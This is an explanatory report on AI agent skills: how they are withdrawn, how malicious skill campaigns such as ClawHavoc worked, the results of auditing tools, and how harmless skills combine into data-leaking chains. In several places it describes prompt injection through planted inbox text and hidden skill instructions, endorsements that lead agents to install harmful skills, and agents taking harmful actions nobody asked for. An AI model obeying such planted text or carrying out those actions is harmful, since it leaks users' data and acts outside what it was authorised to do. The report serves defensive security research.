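Unbrowse lists a skill as active, deprecated or disabled. A deprecated skill has shown signs of unreliability and ranks lower in searches. A disabled skill has confirmed failures and disappears from searches until it passes another check.

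Every six hours, Unbrowse's program on each user's machine calls the web addresses that it can safely read from. Unbrowse compares the structure of the replies with the documented structure, and flags an address for another check if a field has disappeared or changed type. It also counts consecutive failures, but Tham and colleagues write that the rule for deprecating a skill after a certain number of failures was still "in progress". They tested Unbrowse's speed on 94 websites, but not whether its checks withdrew the right skills.

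If three failures in a row were enough to deprecate a skill, an outage of about twelve hours could deprecate a sound one, but a higher threshold would leave broken skills active for longer. The checks only read data, so for an invoice skill they might detect a failed order lookup but not a failure to save a bill. Disabling a skill also doesn't take effect immediately for an agent that used it recently, because each agent keeps its own cache of routes for 24 hours.

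### Why removal misses the copies

Registries can remove skills quickly, but they sometimes remove harmless skills or leave malicious ones available. According to OpenClaw's *clawhub moderation*, banning a publisher from ClawHub hides all of that publisher's skills, including any harmless ones, and lifting the ban restores them. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 skills as malicious, and people could still install 8 of them when it appeared.

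Even complete removal only stops the registry from distributing more copies. After the campaign that Zenity reported, the hosting platforms took down the listings within twelve hours, but *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that copies remained in other repositories and catalogues and on users' machines. The skill format has no mechanism for revoking those copies.

Developers also copy skills from one another, so a skill's publisher may have had no contact with most of the people who hold it. In *Skill Constellations*, Seddik (2026) used the dated history of 2,193,119 adoptions to reconstruct how skills spread between public GitHub repositories. One skill with web design guidelines reached 972 repositories over 12 generations of copying.

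A publisher might try to withdraw such a skill by replacing its text with a warning. Seddik found that only 20.9 percent of copies followed a later edit of their source, so most copies would probably keep the old instructions. He contrasts this with an earlier study's finding that copied code files adopted security fixes in 47 to 84 percent of cases. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because many edits to skills matter less than a security fix.

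A search by content hash can find unchanged copies of a skill, but finding edited copies requires comparing the text. Pasted text may also have no name, version or folder. If a clerk has copied the invoice skill's steps into the general instructions for the firm's agent, deleting the skill leaves those steps in place.

A publisher withdrawing a skill could use a public dataset to find unchanged public copies and contact their owners. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) recorded the repository, path and content hash of 3,797,117 SKILL.md files in July 2026. It wouldn't show copies in private repositories or copies made since.

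### What a recall would need

Withdrawing a remote service is much easier. On the small marketplace mctx, users subscribe to MCP servers. According to mctx's *When a Server You Use Is Deleted*, the marketplace emails subscribers when a developer deletes a server, which then stops working either immediately or within 24 hours. mctx can identify its subscribers and cut off their access. A skill's publisher usually can't do either, so recalling a skill would need three things.

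The deployer needs an inventory of its skills that lists each copy's location, source, version and hash, and the other skills that call it. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reports that in January 2026 no maker of AI agents had an official central registry of all deployed skills. A deployer can still keep an inventory of the skills on its own machines, and it has better access to private copies than an outside registry would.

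Someone trustworthy has to publish a **revocation list**. An entry for a bad release of the invoice skill could give its hash, the reason, the required action and a safe version. The publisher should sign the list, because an attacker who could add entries could disable any skill, including a security check. A hash identifies an exact release, so it misses edited copies. Matching by name catches more copies but may also disable a harmless skill with the same name.

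Finally, the **host agent** has to check the list and act on it. Firefox handles browser extensions similarly, downloading a blocklist and disabling the extensions on it. A host that checks only during installation will miss a skill that turns out to be malicious a week later, so the host should check regularly and again before loading a skill. It also needs a rule for when it can't reach the list. For example, a firm might let the host rely on yesterday's list for a formatting skill but block any skill that can change the firm's accounts.

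Disabling a skill's folder doesn't affect a session that has already loaded the instructions, so the host has to end that session too. The agent could also rebuild the skill from traces in its memory, old transcripts or caches, as *OBLIVION* (Shan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) showed in simulated environments.

### Abandoned skills

Many skills no longer have a publisher who can withdraw them. Someone else may be able to take over the address people install them from.

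The skill marketplaces Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory list skills stored in other people's GitHub repositories. If a repository's owner renames their GitHub account, GitHub redirects visitors from the old address to the new one. But a stranger may be able to register the old account name and create a repository with the same name. The old address then leads to the stranger's files, while the marketplace listing looks the same. GitHub blocks the reuse of repository names that had passed a certain number of downloads, so less popular repositories are more exposed.

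Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, found seven repositories that a stranger could take over in this way, with 121 marketplace skills pointing to them. On Skills.sh, the affected skills had a median of 25 downloads, but one had 2,032. The researchers registered the available account names and kept them so that attackers couldn't use them. Because they had to do this by hand, they checked only repositories with at least five stars, so they may have missed others.

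ClawHub avoids this problem by hosting the files itself. Holzbauer and colleagues recommend that the other marketplaces do the same, keep unchangeable snapshots of skills and retire abandoned names. When a registry hosts the files, however, deleting the original repository no longer stops new installations, so ordinary withdrawal depends more on the registry. When a marketplace only links to the repository, deletion stops new installations immediately but leaves a dead entry in the index. The researchers found 21,800 indexed skills that were no longer in their listed repositories.

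A host agent that verifies a pin would detect a stranger's files, but a firm installing the skill for the first time has no pin to check them against.

### One skill, two timelines

Suppose the firm also has a month-end skill, which closes the accounts and calls the invoice skill for any bills still waiting. The publisher of the invoice skill has written a successor, `supplier-bills`, and wants to retire the old one. With a registry that could record end dates and successors, an orderly retirement might go like this:

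| Date | Publisher and registry | Firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 1 | Deprecate the invoice skill, name the successor and set removal for September 1 | Finds its copies in the inventory and searches its other skills for calls to them |
| March | Continue to fix security flaws in the old skill | Runs its acceptance tests on `supplier-bills` |
| April | No change | Changes the month-end skill to call the successor and tests the two together |
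| May 1 | No change | Disables the invoice skill, but keeps its files and approval rules |
| September 1 | Stop serving the old skill, but keep a page with the reason and successor | Notices nothing |

Six months is only an example, but the period should include at least one month-end, since problems with a monthly task may not show up before then. The firm has to search on March 1 because skills don't declare their dependencies. If the month-end skill comes from another publisher, the firm has to either wait for an update or edit its copy, and editing would invalidate any signature.

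In an emergency, there is no time to prepare a replacement. Suppose instead that someone steals the publisher's account and releases version 1.4.1 of the invoice skill overnight. This timeline assumes that the registry publishes a revocation list and that the firm's host agents check it every hour:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 9:00 | A user reports that version 1.4.1 sends suppliers' bank details to an unknown server. |
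| 9:20 | The registry stops serving that version and locks the publisher's account. The firm's copy still works. |
| 9:40 | The registry adds the version's hash to its revocation list. |
| 10:00 | The firm's host agents read the list, disable the skill and end any sessions that have loaded it. |
| 10:05 | The month-end skill can't find the invoice skill and stops. A clerk enters the urgent bills by hand. |
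| By noon | The firm replaces the passwords its agent could reach, looks for edited copies and checks recent bills for changed bank details. |
| Next day | The firm restores version 1.4.0 after comparing its hash with the one it recorded at review. |
| Next week | The publisher, back in control of the account, releases version 1.4.2. Version 1.4.1 stays on the list. |

The step at 10:05 is the least certain. An agent that can't find the invoice skill may try to enter the bills anyway, without the skill's approval rule. Unless the host agent enforces that rule itself, the month-end skill should include an instruction to stop if the invoice skill is missing.

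Without a revocation list, the firm's copy would keep sending out bank details after 10:00, until someone there heard about the attack and disabled the skill on every machine.

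## Whether inspection can show that one skill is safe

A revocation list helps only after someone has noticed a problem. To avoid installing a harmful skill in the first place, the firm could ask for an audit, an inspection of one version of the skill that ends in a verdict. An audit of the invoice skill might try to establish any of the following:

- None of its files match malware that security companies already know.
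- It contains no hidden instructions, so a human reviewer sees everything the agent will read.
- What it can do fits its stated purpose. It reads invoices and orders and saves draft bills, and has no reason to open browser passwords.
- Its publisher hasn't made a dangerous mistake, such as telling the agent to write the accounts password to a log.

A program can check a skill for known malware in seconds, but a new attack won't be in its database. Mistakes are the hardest to rule out by reading the skill's files, because their effect can depend on how a particular model interprets an instruction.

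### Malicious and careless skills

*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls a skill malicious if it carries an attacker's intent, so that an agent that faithfully follows the skill does what the attacker wants. A carelessly written skill can do as much damage without anyone intending it. The difference matters because a registry should remove a malicious skill but can ask the publisher of a carelessly written one to fix it.

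*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, a survey of 3,984 skills by the security company Snyk, found at least one critical security issue in 13.4 percent of them. That is about 530 skills, roughly seven times the 76 (1.9 percent) that it confirmed as malicious. Counting skills with any flaw raises the rate to 36.8 percent. Jiang and colleagues gave that figure as ClawHub's malicious-skill rate, and it probably came from this survey, because the title of a Snyk announcement mentions 1,467 "malicious payloads", which is 36.8 percent of 3,984.

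Some skills are hard to place in either group. The antivirus company ESET describes a skill for scoring video quality that must read an access key from the user's computer to work. An auditor would have no grounds to reject it, but its author could later change it to send the key elsewhere.

### ClawHavoc and its changing count

The best-known malicious skills came from ClawHavoc, a campaign on OpenClaw's registry, ClawHub. According to VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*, the attackers signed up in late January 2026, when anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish there. They uploaded skills disguised as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools and automatic updaters.

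*ClawHavoc* (2026), the report in which the security company Koi named the campaign, explains how the attack worked. Each skill had a professional-looking description whose prerequisites section told the user to install another program first. On a Mac, that program was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals passwords, browser data, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

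Reports of the campaign give its size as anything from just over 300 skills to nearly 1,200. The counts have different dates and methods:

| Date in 2026 | Count | Method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By February 3 | 341 malicious skills, 335 of them from ClawHavoc | Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, and a researcher validated every finding |
| By February 5 | 1,184 malicious packages | Researchers traced packages to 12 publisher accounts |
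| February 16 | 824 malicious skills | Koi continued scanning as ClawHub grew to more than 10,700 skills |

Underhill (2026) gives the first date in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub*. The registry's growth explains why Koi's count more than doubled, but it can't explain the 1,184, which is higher than Koi's second count and dates from eleven days earlier. The likely reason is that Koi looked for malicious skills among those on the registry, whereas a count by account can include everything the attackers uploaded, even packages that ClawHub had already taken down. "Over 300" therefore fairly describes what Koi confirmed in its first audit, and "nearly 1,200" what researchers attributed to the attackers' accounts.

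Percentages are even less reliable. The 11 percent mentioned earlier comes from dividing 1,184 by 10,700, but those numbers are from different dates. In March, Cisco said the campaign had planted over 800 skills, roughly 20 percent of the registry, which would be true only if ClawHub had held about 4,000 skills. Koi's first audit took both its numbers at the same time, and they give 12 percent (341 of 2,857).

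### Why the surveys disagree

Other researchers have looked beyond this one campaign. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on 35,878 skills submitted to its malware-checking service. ESET scanned nearly 900,000 skills, according to Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026). *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Yi Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers 98,380 skills from public registries. It is an early version of *Do Not Mention This to the User*, so the two papers shouldn't count as separate evidence.

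| Survey | Sample | What it counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Koi, first audit | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | Malicious skills, each validated by a researcher | 341 (11.9%) |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | 3,984 skills | Malicious skills confirmed by hand | 76 (1.9%) |
| *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* | 98,380 skills from public registries | Malicious skills confirmed by their behaviour | 157 (0.16%) |
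| ESET, in Help Net Security | Nearly 900,000 skills | Skills that ESET's analysis classed as malicious | Over 3,000 (0.3%) |
| VirusTotal | 35,878 skills submitted to it | Skills that its automated pipeline classed as malicious | 6,637 (18.5%) |

The highest rate is more than a hundred times the lowest, but the studies chose and counted skills differently, so the gap doesn't show how much more dangerous one registry is than another. People may send a skill to VirusTotal because they already suspect it, which would raise the rate. Koi examined one registry in the middle of an attack, when a few publishers were uploading dozens of near-identical skills, and counted each copy separately. Counting only confirmed attacks gives a lower number because it excludes false alarms and also real attacks that nobody could reproduce.

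Even one company's rate can change quickly with its sample. Between March and May 2026, the number of skills ESET had scanned rose from 60,000 to almost 900,000, and the number of malicious ones rose from about 600 to over 3,000, so the rate fell from 1 percent to about 0.3 percent.

Liu reports that another large study, by Ling and colleagues, analysed 40,285 publicly listed Claude skills. It found many redundant skills, a concentration in software engineering, and safety risks such as actions that change data or affect the whole system. A skill that deletes old files can be risky in this sense and still do exactly what its user wants, so the study's risk figures measure something different and don't belong in the table.

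VirusTotal's most useful finding for auditors is that 62 percent of the malicious skills contained no malicious code, only harmful instructions in ordinary language. One skill for looking up health statistics contained an instruction to always report zero for malaria in Nigeria, whatever the data showed. An antivirus program that looks for harmful code would miss that instruction.

### Rules, models, people and sandboxes

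The quickest kind of audit uses a scanner that applies pattern rules to a skill's files. It searches for suspicious features, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it, and gives the same answer every time. However, it can't determine whether the skill has a good reason for the command. Churchill (2026), in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, ran the rules in NVIDIA's SkillSpector on his company's skills. The scanner recommended against installing 15, almost all of them official plugins from the makers of tools the company uses. If the company had let the scanner block installations, it would have lost much of its standard toolkit. This was one small test, and it didn't use the scanner's optional model.

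A language model can take a skill's purpose into account. In February 2026, VirusTotal (2026) extended its Code Insight feature to OpenClaw skills. A Gemini model reads SKILL.md, then the scripts and other files it mentions, and summarises what the skill does rather than what it claims to do. ClawHub now uses this for every skill published there. According to PCQuest, the registry checks the package's hash for an existing VirusTotal verdict and sends the package for analysis if there is none. It approves harmless skills, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. According to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, ClawHub also rescans all active skills daily.

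Models can invent findings, so their findings need to be checked. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used models to compare the declared and actual capabilities of 49,943 OpenClaw skills. Its system rejects any claim about a capability unless the model quotes the passage that supports it, which a person can then check. A skill fails if it does something undisclosed or declares a permission it never uses. Unit 42 considers only undisclosed behaviour dangerous, since unused permissions are nearly always left over from a template.

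Human reviewers can judge an unusual skill better than a fixed rule can, but they work slowly and tend to look in the expected places. Koi found two skills that searched a prediction market as advertised but contained a backdoor among hundreds of lines of working code. The backdoor opened during an ordinary search, so a reviewer who had checked only the installation steps would have missed it. In 90 of VirusTotal's 6,637 malicious skills, the author concealed the harmful instruction, so a reviewer's screen might not show what the agent would read. VirusTotal advises reviewing the raw file, including the very end, instead of the formatted page.

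Studies in 2026, including one by Ji and colleagues, found that attackers could evade install-time scanners at high rates. Some auditors therefore also run the skill in a sandbox and record what it does. This takes longer and reveals only what the skill does during the test.

The firm should also be careful about where it gets its scanner. Koi later found malicious skills on ClawHub that posed as security scanners, and ESET found scanner skills that made only basic checks.

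### SkillLite, which reads the files

Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLLITE*, wanted an audit that a company could run on its own computers, without sending confidential skills to an outside service. Small models that fit on such computers often miss attacks when they have to read a whole package at once. SkillLite divides the work:

1. Ordinary programs search every file for behaviour that matters to security, such as reading sensitive data, contacting outside servers, running commands or trying to bypass the user's approval.
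2. A small model reads SKILL.md and lists the capabilities the skill should need. Network access is normal for a skill that puts websites online, for example, but odd for one that formats documents.
3. SkillLite attaches each finding to the surrounding text or code and combines the findings with the list of expected capabilities.
4. The model judges whether the behaviour is necessary, whether anything in the files gives an innocent explanation, and how serious the risk is. It then returns a verdict with reasons.

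For the invoice skill, the search might find a script that reads the accounts password. The model would then have to decide whether saving a draft bill requires that password.

Ou and colleagues compared SkillLite with other scanners on three collections of malicious and harmless skills. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of malicious skills the scanner missed, then the percentage of harmless skills it wrongly flagged.

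| Test set (malicious, harmless) | SkillLite | Cisco, rules only | Cisco, with a model | Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MalSkillBench (3,944, 4,000) | 13.2 / 5.1 | 74.3 / 12.0 | 9.3 / 46.0 | 8.9 / 23.0 |
| SkillTrustBench (2,863, 1,643) | 3.9 / 5.0 | 28.7 / 13.8 | 5.0 / 43.6 | 9.9 / 23.7 |
| MaliciousAgentSkillsBench (157, 299) | 26.3 / 4.8 | 92.8 / 4.4 | 18.5 / 26.4 | 12.7 / 16.7 |

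SkillLite raised few false alarms on all three sets and took under 30 seconds per skill. But it missed about a quarter of the 157 confirmed malicious skills in MaliciousAgentSkillsBench, all of which Yi Liu and colleagues found in public registries. Ou and colleagues report that its remaining errors on this set were mainly skills whose sensitive behaviour seemed to fit their stated purpose. AI-Infra-Guard missed half as many malicious skills but raised more than three times as many false alarms. A firm that installs five skills a year might accept the extra false alarms, but a registry with thousands of uploads would struggle to review them all.

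Without the step that works out the skill's purpose, SkillLite missed 70.8 percent of the malicious skills in SkillTrustBench instead of 3.9 percent. However, Ou and colleagues had removed 1,014 "suspicious" skills from that set to get a clear division between malicious and harmless. Many skills that are hard to audit probably belong in this middle group. The researchers also ran the rival scanners on small models, so the comparison doesn't show how well those scanners would do with a stronger one.

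A single accuracy figure is of little use to a buyer, as the results for Cisco's rules show. In this study, the rules caught 71.3, 25.7 and 7.2 percent of malicious skills, depending on the test set. Ji and colleagues tested Cisco's static scanner on 622 real attacks from MalSkillBench, and it caught 98.6 percent.

### SkillDetonate, which runs the skill

Ji and colleagues' own auditor, SkillDetonate, has an agent carry out the skill inside a container. Whenever something tries to open a sensitive file, such as a password store, SkillDetonate returns a unique marker instead of the contents. It then tracks the marker through files, programs and the agent's text. If the skill writes further instructions while it runs, the agent follows those too.

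SkillDetonate reports a skill as malicious if marked data goes to an outside address that isn't on an approved list. It also reports a skill that writes outside the permitted folders, or that installs or runs a program from an untrusted source. An invoice skill that sent the accounts password to a stranger's server would break the first rule. The skill that misreported malaria figures would probably pass, since a skill can give a false answer without using a forbidden file or connection.

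SkillDetonate detected 96.7 percent of the artificially constructed attacks in a benchmark and wrongly flagged 2 percent of harmless skills. Following the marked data mainly prevented false alarms. Without it, detection barely changed, but the false-alarm rate rose to 16 percent, because many harmless skills also open sensitive files or use the network.

The 2 percent false-alarm rate comes from only three false alarms in 150 harmless examples, which were apparently three versions each of 50 skills. A larger test could easily give a rate twice as high.

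To test SkillDetonate on real attacks, Ji and colleagues began with 703 malicious skills and kept the 622 whose effects they could reproduce in a Linux sandbox. It detected 87.3 percent, averaged over the original skills and disguised versions. If it had also run on the other 81 and missed them all, the figure would have been about 77 percent. Testing only on Linux is a limitation for a firm whose staff use Macs, because some attacks work only on Macs.

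Most of the misses occurred because the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't carry it out. Other cases needed a server or an account that the sandbox lacked, and a few ran past the 15-minute limit. The tests used a DeepSeek model in an agent program called OpenCode. Another model might have obeyed the instruction, so a pass is weaker evidence for a firm that uses a different model or agent program.

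The average run took 153 seconds. At that rate, one machine would need about 18 days to check 10,000 skills, though a registry could divide the work among many machines. Ji and colleagues still recommend pattern scanning as a quick first filter, as long as nobody treats a clean result as proof that a skill is trustworthy.

### How much an alarm or a pass is worth

A detection rate of 87 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2 percent sound good, but most skills are harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many mistaken alarms. Suppose a registry checks 10,000 skills, of which 1 percent are malicious:

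| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious | 87 | 13 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 285 | 9,715 | 10,000 |

Only 87 of the 285 flagged skills, or 31 percent, are malicious. A registry that banned every publisher with a flagged skill would mostly punish innocent people. If a person instead spent 20 minutes reviewing each flagged skill, the work would take 95 hours.

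A pass is more informative, because it lowers the chance that a skill is malicious from one in 100 to about one in 750. That is a large reduction in risk for a firm installing a single skill, but the registry still has 13 malicious skills on sale that passed the audit.

In general, if $p$ is the share of skills that are malicious, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged skill is malicious is

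$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}.$$

The answer depends heavily on $p$, which is still very uncertain despite the surveys. If $p$ is 0.16 percent, as reported in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, only about 6 or 7 percent of flagged skills would be malicious. If it is 12 percent, as Koi found during ClawHavoc, about 86 percent would be. Registry operators should therefore be much more concerned about a flag from the same scanner during an attack.

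The calculation also combines an 87 percent detection rate measured on real malicious skills with a 2 percent false-alarm rate measured on harmless examples in the artificial benchmark. Nobody has shown that SkillDetonate would achieve both rates on one registry. If its false-alarm rate on ordinary skills were 5 percent, close to SkillLite's, it would flag 495 harmless skills instead of 198.

### What an audit certificate should state

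Given these error rates, no auditor can honestly certify that a skill is safe. An auditor can certify that certain checks on a certain version found no problem, which is useful if the certificate gives enough detail for the firm to judge whether it applies to its own agent. For the invoice skill, it might contain:

| Entry | Example | Why the firm needs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version | 1.4.0, with a hash of the whole folder | To confirm that its copy is the one the auditor examined |
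| Model | The exact model used in the sandbox runs | Another model may follow an instruction that this one ignored |
| Host agent | The program, its version and its permission settings | The host determines what the skill can reach |
| Date | October 20, 2026 | To know which attacks and scanner rules existed at the time |
| Checks made | The scanners and their versions, the files a person read, the tasks run in the sandbox, and every unresolved finding | To see what nobody checked |
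| Expiry | January 20, 2027, or earlier if the skill, model or host changes | To know when to ask for a new audit |

The list of checks matters most to a reader judging how strong the evidence is, because "passed a security scan" could mean a tenth of a second of pattern matching or several hours of work by a specialist. The list should also include known error rates and the test sets they come from.

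A certificate needs an expiry date even if the skill's folder never changes, because outside text the skill relies on can change. Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that AIR's test plugin passed Cisco's and NVIDIA's scanners, and its outside text changed after review. A certificate should therefore name any web pages the skill relies on and expire sooner if it lists any. Three months is only an example, and a skill that can change the firm's accounts might need a new audit every month.

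A skill's certificate should stop applying as soon as the publisher releases a new version. In one family of clones that Zenity reported, an update made the skills malicious. The family had more than 1.7 million installations, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, though that figure doesn't count unique users. A certificate for the harmless version would have been accurate, and the attackers could have used it to advertise the skill.

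The host agent can enforce this rule by comparing the skill's folder with the certified hash before each use, a check that Ji and colleagues also suggest. The check would stop any skill that updates itself, even for a good reason. The firm can reasonably accept that inconvenience for a skill that enters bills.

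## Whether safe skills stay safe together

An audit certificate covers one skill, but an agent usually has several. Suppose the firm installs two more. One reads the files in the firm's `sales` folder and adds up the figures, and the other sends requests to a website that gives exchange rates. The firm rejects any skill that can both read its files and send data out, because it could leak the accounts. The file skill has no network access and the exchange-rate skill can't open files, so both pass. But an agent with both skills can read the sales figures and send them out in a web request.

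Write $\text{Cap}(X)$ for the set of things that $X$ can do. The firm's rule rejects $X$ when

$$\{\text{read files},\ \text{use network}\} \subseteq \text{Cap}(X).$$

The agent meets this condition even though neither skill does, because the agent has the capabilities of every skill it loads. The firm applied the rule to each skill when it should have applied it to the agent.

Some agents would break the rule before loading any skill. For example, a coding agent with a command line can already read files and use the network. The two skills give it only instructions, though these may make it more likely to use the two abilities together. A new combination of skills matters most when one of them gives the agent access it lacked, such as a password or a connection to an MCP server.

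### The one-way result

Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that two agents may together be able to reach a forbidden result that neither can reach alone. The proof uses rules that take effect only when several capabilities are present at once. Suppose the firm forbids any agent that can change a supplier's bank details, approve a bill and pay it. Three skills could each supply one of these abilities, and an auditor who checked only pairs would miss the danger because every pair would pass. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied this kind of failure for decades, and has a provisional patent on a method of checking for it.

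In October 2026, Zhou, Yang and colleagues, in *Runaway Reaction* (2026), stated the relation between a combination and its parts more exactly. For a skill $s$ with a set $C(s)$ of $m$ capabilities, they consider every ordered arrangement of one or more different capabilities:

$$G(s) = \bigcup_{k=1}^{m} P^{k}_{C(s)},$$

where $P^{k}_{C(s)}$ contains the arrangements of exactly $k$ capabilities. If $Q$ is the set of safe arrangements and $s_i \oplus s_j$ is the combination of two skills, then

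$$G(s_i \oplus s_j) \subseteq Q \;\Rightarrow\; G(s_i) \subseteq Q \;\text{ and }\; G(s_j) \subseteq Q.$$

A combination of two skills can do anything either skill can do alone, so if everything the combination can do is safe, each skill is safe too. The reverse doesn't follow, because the combination also allows arrangements that use both skills, which neither skill allows alone.

A small case shows how many new arrangements there can be. Say the file skill can read a file and add up figures, while the exchange-rate skill can send a request and convert an amount. The file skill has four arrangements: read, add, read then add, and add then read. The exchange-rate skill also has four. Together they have four capabilities, which give

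$$4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 64$$

arrangements of one, two, three and four steps. Eight of these were available before, so 56 are new. With five different capabilities each, the two skills would have 325 arrangements apiece and nearly ten million together.

These numbers greatly overstate the practical risk. Most arrangements are pointless or harmless, and an agent with a task won't try them at random. An arrangement also doesn't specify what data passes from one step to the next. For example, reading a file and then sending a request is harmless if the request contains only a currency name.

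Zhou and colleagues also ran experiments that suggest the risk of harm depends heavily on which skills are combined. They compared ways of choosing pairs of unmodified public skills, testing 560 pairs per method across eight kinds of harm, with prompts that contained only an ordinary task. Randomly chosen pairs caused the harm in 3.1 percent of cases, compared with 17.0 percent for pairs that the researchers picked for having complementary capabilities.

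The theorem concerns what a combination of skills could do, which may differ from what an agent does in a test. Suppose a firm has one skill that emails reports and another that first removes bank details from them. The firm tests the two together, finds no leak, and later uninstalls the second skill. The first may now send out the bank details. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the pair could always have sent a report without removing anything. The firm should therefore test again after removing a skill as well as after adding one.

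### How common risky pairs are

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, looked for risky pairs among 1,520 skills from ClawHub. Their system, SkillReact, works in three steps:

1. It searches each skill's text and code for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over the network, reading credentials and starting programs.
2. It compares each skill with ten forbidden combinations of capabilities and sets aside any skill that matches one by itself.
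3. It pairs the remaining skills, merges their capabilities, and flags a pair if the merged list matches a forbidden combination.

The second step removed 869 skills. The remaining 651 form 211,575 pairs, and SkillReact flagged 47,075 of them, or 22.25 percent. Nearly 72 percent of the flagged pairs combined file reading with outgoing network access, as the firm's two skills did.

The raw rate is much too high because the search also picks up capabilities that a skill's text only mentions. For example, the phrase "no API keys needed" can count as a sign that the skill uses credentials. Wang and colleagues therefore drew 200 matches, 20 for each forbidden combination. Two models assessed each match, and then a person decided whether both capabilities were real and a plausible task could lead to the harm. After weighting by how common each combination was, they estimated that 18.2 percent of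 matches were valid, with a 95 percent interval from 11.3 to 27.4 percent. If matches for the same pair of skills tend to be valid or invalid together, about 4 percent of all pairs in the sample, or roughly 8,600, carry a real risk.

Even the corrected estimate is rough. One person made all the decisions after seeing the models' answers. File reading with network access accounts for 43 percent of the weight, and its estimate is based on only 2 valid matches out of 20.

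Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) used a stricter method in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*. Their program, KnotScryer, connects two skills only if their files contain evidence that the second accepts the kind of data the first produces, and that the agent can see the first skill's output and supply the second skill's input. It then looks for routes by which private data could leak or untrusted text could trigger a powerful action.

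KnotScryer found 612 such chains among 13,598 skills that ClawHub had labelled clean. The researchers tested the chains in an isolated network by planting misleading text in material that the first skill reads. In one test, the user told the agent only to check the email and handle what was needed. A message in the inbox asked for contract figures, and the agent sent them to the attacker. Across three models and three host agents, the agents completed 79.2 percent of the chains, though they had up to two tries at each one.

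KnotScryer's alarms are therefore usually right, but it probably misses many chains. Among 1,062 popular skills, it found 13 chains, while a crude method that matches risk labels produced 829,462 candidates. Li and colleagues tested 500 of those candidates at random, and even the most resistant host agent completed 1.6 percent of them. If the same rate holds for the rest, more than 13,000 candidates would work on that agent.

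Single-skill audits are still useful against these chains. Cisco's scanner had labelled every skill safe in only 84 of the 612 chains, or 13.7 percent. Another 522 contained at least one skill that ClawHub had passed but Cisco's scanner had labelled unsafe. A firm that rejected every skill the scanner flagged would have avoided most of the chains, but it would probably also have rejected many harmless skills.

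### When models act on a combination

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would attempt the harm. In 81 trials with short descriptions of two capabilities, three Claude models issued a forbidden command 17 times (21 percent). None of the 27 trials with a hidden instruction led to a forbidden command, so all 17 followed a request from the user.

The researchers then gave the models the full text of real skills and asked them directly to download a script from the internet and run it. Claude Haiku 4.5 started the download in all 39 trials, and in 36 it also issued the command to run the script. All 13 pairs of skills in these trials included the same popular notes skill, so they weren't a broad sample. In a later test with cleaner settings and nine trials per model, Haiku 4.5 issued both commands every time. Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused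 once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always refused.

A control experiment kept the harmful request the same and changed only the installed skills. Six models from other companies each answered three times per condition:

| Skills in the prompt | Complied |
| --- | --- |
| None | 17 of 18 |
| The notes skill alone | 12 of 18 |
| Its partner alone | 11 of 18 |
| Two unrelated skills | 12 of 18 |
| The risky pair | 11 of 18 |

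The models complied most often with no skills installed, so the risky pair evidently didn't make them more likely to comply. Wang and colleagues conclude that the installed skills determine what an agent can reach, while the model determines whether the agent uses it. But the models had no tools and answered only in text, so "complied" means only that they agreed or wrote out the commands. Nobody ran the same control on Haiku 4.5, which produced the most striking results.

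### Three routes from one skill to the next

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*. Their benchmark, SCR-Bench, tests three routes by which a harmless-looking skill can affect what an agent does with the next one. A trial counts as harmful only if something changes in a simulated environment or the agent approves a risky request, regardless of what the agent says about the risk.

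In **capability flow**, the first skill finds a target and the second acts on it. At the firm, one skill might list the folders that hold payroll data, and another might change who can open a folder. Xie and colleagues built 150 such cases and ran each five times per condition on nine models. The average rate of harm was zero with the first skill alone and 1.4 percent with the second alone. With both skills and an ordinary request, it rose to 33.6 percent. Telling the agent to use both skills raised it only slightly, to 35.9 percent.

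The baselines are low partly because of how trials are scored. A trial counts only if the second skill acts on the target that the first one found, so an agent with just the first skill can't score. An agent that did similar damage in another way would also score zero. But the 33.6 percent is informative even without the baselines, because nobody had asked for the harmful action.

In **trust transfer**, the first skill endorses something that the agent then installs. Five models each decided 401 times whether to install a harmful skill from a simulated marketplace. On average, they installed it in 1.1 percent of trials without an endorsement and in 83.9 percent after a review skill had endorsed it. However, a review skill that endorses something harmful is hardly safe, even if it contains no malicious code. The trials also don't show whether an endorsement from a web page would have worked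 as well.

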